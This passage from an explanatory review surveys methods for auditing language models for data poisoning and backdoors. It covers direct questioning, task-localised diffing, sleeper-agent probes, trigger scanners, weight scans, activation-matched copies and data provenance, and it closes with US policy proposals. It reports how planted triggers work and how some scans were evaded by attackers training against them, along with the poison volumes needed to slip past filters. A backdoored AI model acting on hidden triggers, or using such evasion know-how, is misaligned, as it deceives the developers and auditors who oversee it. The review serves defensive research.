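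Direct questions raised suspicion in 100% of the tests of models with an untriggered preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of the tests of an unpoisoned model. Supplying the opening words gave mixed results, and Petri's scores hardly distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. If one model in a hundred were poisoned and these rates held, only about 3% of the alarms from direct questioning would come from poisoned models. An auditor would need to follow up each alarm, ideally by asking the original model the same questions.

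Direct questions and supplied openings did much worse on the models in which a mention of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. A general question doesn't mention Reagan, so it doesn't trigger the preference. An auditor would have to mention Reagan in a question about religion, and then notice that the model chose Catholicism more often. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model mostly missed a secret loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured. However, a model that monitored the training data did identify poisoned examples.

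Better prompts can help auditors find hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with such behaviours, trained in various ways not to confess them. An investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to generate many different prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent, so testing a tool by itself doesn't guarantee that it will improve an audit.

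Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, documents that stated a rule planted a stronger backdoor than dialogues that demonstrated it. Attackers may therefore have to choose between framing that implants a behaviour more strongly and framing that is harder to detect, but nobody has measured both effects in the same models.

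An auditor can also look systematically for differences between the fine-tuned model and the original. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied attacks in which the type of task serves as the trigger. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes a short poem. They trained 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones, then audited them in two steps:

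1. They ranked 141 types of task by how much fine-tuning had changed the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. For the top three, they looked for words or phrases that appeared in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, so most of its misses were on weak attacks. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

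The first step was essential. When the researchers skipped it and searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones, and used about 31 times as much computing time. The audit also depends on a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When that task was missing, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. The second step looks for repeated words, so it would probably miss a political slant that the model worded differently each time.

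### Testing with cues from the training data

A developer who has the training data can turn its distinctive features into test cues. Dubiński and colleagues did this with their question about a fishing trip, which they paired with one about a road trip. A full test puts both versions to the fine-tuned model and the untouched one:

effect of the trigger = (*F*(cue) − *F*(plain)) − (*U*(cue) − *U*(plain))

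*F* and *U* are the rates of bad answers in the fine-tuned and untouched models. Unlike the added effect defined earlier, this measure also leaves out misbehaviour that the training causes even when the cue is absent.

The test should include several questions. Overall, misalignment under the Python cue rose with the share of insecure code in the data, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. This pattern held across six training runs. A developer who asked only one of those questions could conclude that a heavily poisoned model was safer than a lightly poisoned one.

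If the developer doesn't have the data, the amount of testing grows quickly with the number of possible cues. Testing one cue on two models, with eight questions and 100 answers to each, takes 1,600 answers. Testing 1,000 cues would take 1.6 million, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten harmless cues. Finding a trigger that combines two cues, like the one left by inoculating the Hitler model, would require searching nearly 500,000 pairs. A developer who knows the training prompt can use hidden-state similarity to decide which cues to try first, but an outside auditor may not know the prompt.

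### When the auditor can see inside the model

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a very simple way to tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, they describe a probe, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity. They took the activity *h* at the end of short texts in which an assistant gave a worrying or a reassuring answer, and calculated

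*v* = average *h*(worrying) − average *h*(reassuring)

The score for a new prompt is *v* · *h*(prompt), which measures how far the model's activity points in the worrying direction. One probe used only two texts. The assistant is asked if it is a helpful AI and answers no in one text and yes in the other. Neither text mentioned the trigger year or insecure code, but the probe scored a prompt that would set off the backdoor higher than a safe prompt 99.3% of the time. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt in the original Claude 2 model, so the probe wasn't just recognizing dates.

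The probe may not work this well elsewhere. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor was unusually prominent inside these models. The researchers thought their method of planting it might be responsible. The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. A company could use it to detect when a deployed model is about to misbehave, but it doesn't help an auditor choose which prompts to try.

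*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites evidence that different misaligned models develop similar internal directions for deception. If so, a developer could look for the same direction in many models. However, the evidence comes from models with an internal conflict, such as one between what they represent as true and what they say. A model that has simply come to prefer Reagan, or one that treats its harmful behaviour as right, may have no such conflict.

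Scanners try to find the trigger itself. Microsoft released research on one in February 2026 that relies on three common features of backdoored models:

- They tend to memorize the poisoned examples and reproduce parts of them when prompted with the special tokens that format a chat.
- When the trigger is present, their attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their answers become much more predictable.
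- Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact string.

The scanner extracts memorized text, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how much they affect the model in these ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models.

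This method requires access to the model's parameters and assumes that the model has memorized the poisoned training examples. That assumption doesn't hold for an inductive backdoor. No example in the Terminator dataset contains the year 1984, so a model trained on it can't leak a training example containing that year.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to scan for backdoor triggers without running the model. It calculates a statistic from the parameters and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when an attacker changed the training to evade the scan, the scan found the trigger in none of 16 models. In eight of those models, the backdoor still worked every time.

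Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid assuming any particular kind of trigger. They take a public model they trust and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compare the two on other prompts:

score(*x*) = sum over layers of ‖*h*(copy, *x*) − *h*(suspect, *x*)‖

The copy has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but was never trained on the suspect's response to the trigger. A high score therefore marks a prompt on which the suspect does something the copy didn't learn. Prompts on subjects related to the trigger also score higher than usual, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly.

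In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, prompts related to the trigger ranked well above chance, though the size of the signal varied widely. On a version of the score that compares only directions, triggers for a backdoor about loving Harry Potter scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while those for a backdoor that required two conditions scored only 7 above. The test prompts included a few groups that the researchers chose for being close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. If the trigger is a rare string of characters, a collection might contain no prompts close to it. Attackers who knew about the method and trained against it couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, but the researchers tried only one natural attack of this kind.

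Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether a model they had backdoored themselves had memorized its poisoned training data, and found only weak evidence that it had. Microsoft's scanner might therefore have trouble detecting that backdoor.

Fine-tuning can leave traces in how a model processes even unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. The difference often points to the subject of the training, and adding it to the model's activity as it generates text can make that subject clearer. *Diff Mining* (2026) finds similar clues in the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to each token. Both methods need the original model. They also reveal the subject of harmless fine-tuning, so an auditor still has to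 decide whether the training was malicious. A small amount of poison in a varied dataset might leave a much fainter trace.

The evidence is mixed on whether auditors need access to a model's internals to find hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne argue that questioning alone is unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties, and that methods with internal access can often succeed where it fails. But the agent in *AuditBench* did best by questioning models, and Sun and colleagues found that internal differences located the poisoned task no better than output probabilities did. Questioning may be enough when varied prompts can elicit the hidden behaviour. It has little chance of guessing a long random string, so finding that kind of trigger probably requires access to the model's internals.

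### Recording where the data came from

Provenance records show where training data came from and what has happened to it since. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address and date of each page, the model that generated each synthetic example, and every filter or edit applied to the data. If an audit later finds a problem, investigators could use these records to trace it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signed records for each saved version of a model, listing its data, settings and test results. They further recommend planting known bad examples in the data to check that nobody has sabotaged the filters.

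They argue that filtering isn't enough on its own. If 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99.9% of poison, an attacker would need to publish about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token collection. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough in a collection hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It also doesn't account for how conspicuous 250,000 similar documents might be. But it shows why a filter that misses one poisoned document in a thousand may not be enough.

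Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect the data behind inductive backdoors, subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer. They are probably too pessimistic about Phantom Transfer, since people and models in follow-up studies could often identify the hidden preference from the data. For subliminal learning, if the supplier recorded which model wrote the data, a developer could tell when the teacher and student share a base model. The developer still wouldn't know the teacher's system prompt unless the supplier also recorded it truthfully.

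A full record of training, with the model's parameters and other details saved at every step, would probably take too much storage. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their security measures would slow developers down. Dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams, for example, would make an insider's attack harder but could also make the filters worse.

Because they doubt that companies will pay for enough of this themselves, they propose four steps for the US government:

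- **Test attacks.** Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and specialist firms would try to poison models. A 1997 military exercise of this kind exposed weaknesses that led to major reforms.
- **Voluntary security standards.** These would have three levels, for attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion. Companies could choose protections that suit their risks, and agencies could use the levels when buying AI.
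- **A centre for sharing information about attacks.** Companies may currently fear that sharing details of data poisoning would break antitrust law, so the proposal includes legal protection.
- **Research programmes.** One would work on detecting tampered models, another on securing the computers that train them, and a third on using models safely when nobody can be sure they are clean.

Banerjee and Aarne's third programme reflects their view that an audit may never provide certainty. A company can still log what a model does, limit its access and run it in an isolated environment. They also suggest that government staff have models from several developers check one another's work, since an attacker is less likely to have compromised them all.

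The test attacks could ruin an expensive training run, so the attackers would work on replicas, but Banerjee and Aarne aren't confident that this would be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test poisoned pretraining data, because the planted behaviour would have to survive every later stage of training before anyone could tell whether the attack had worked.
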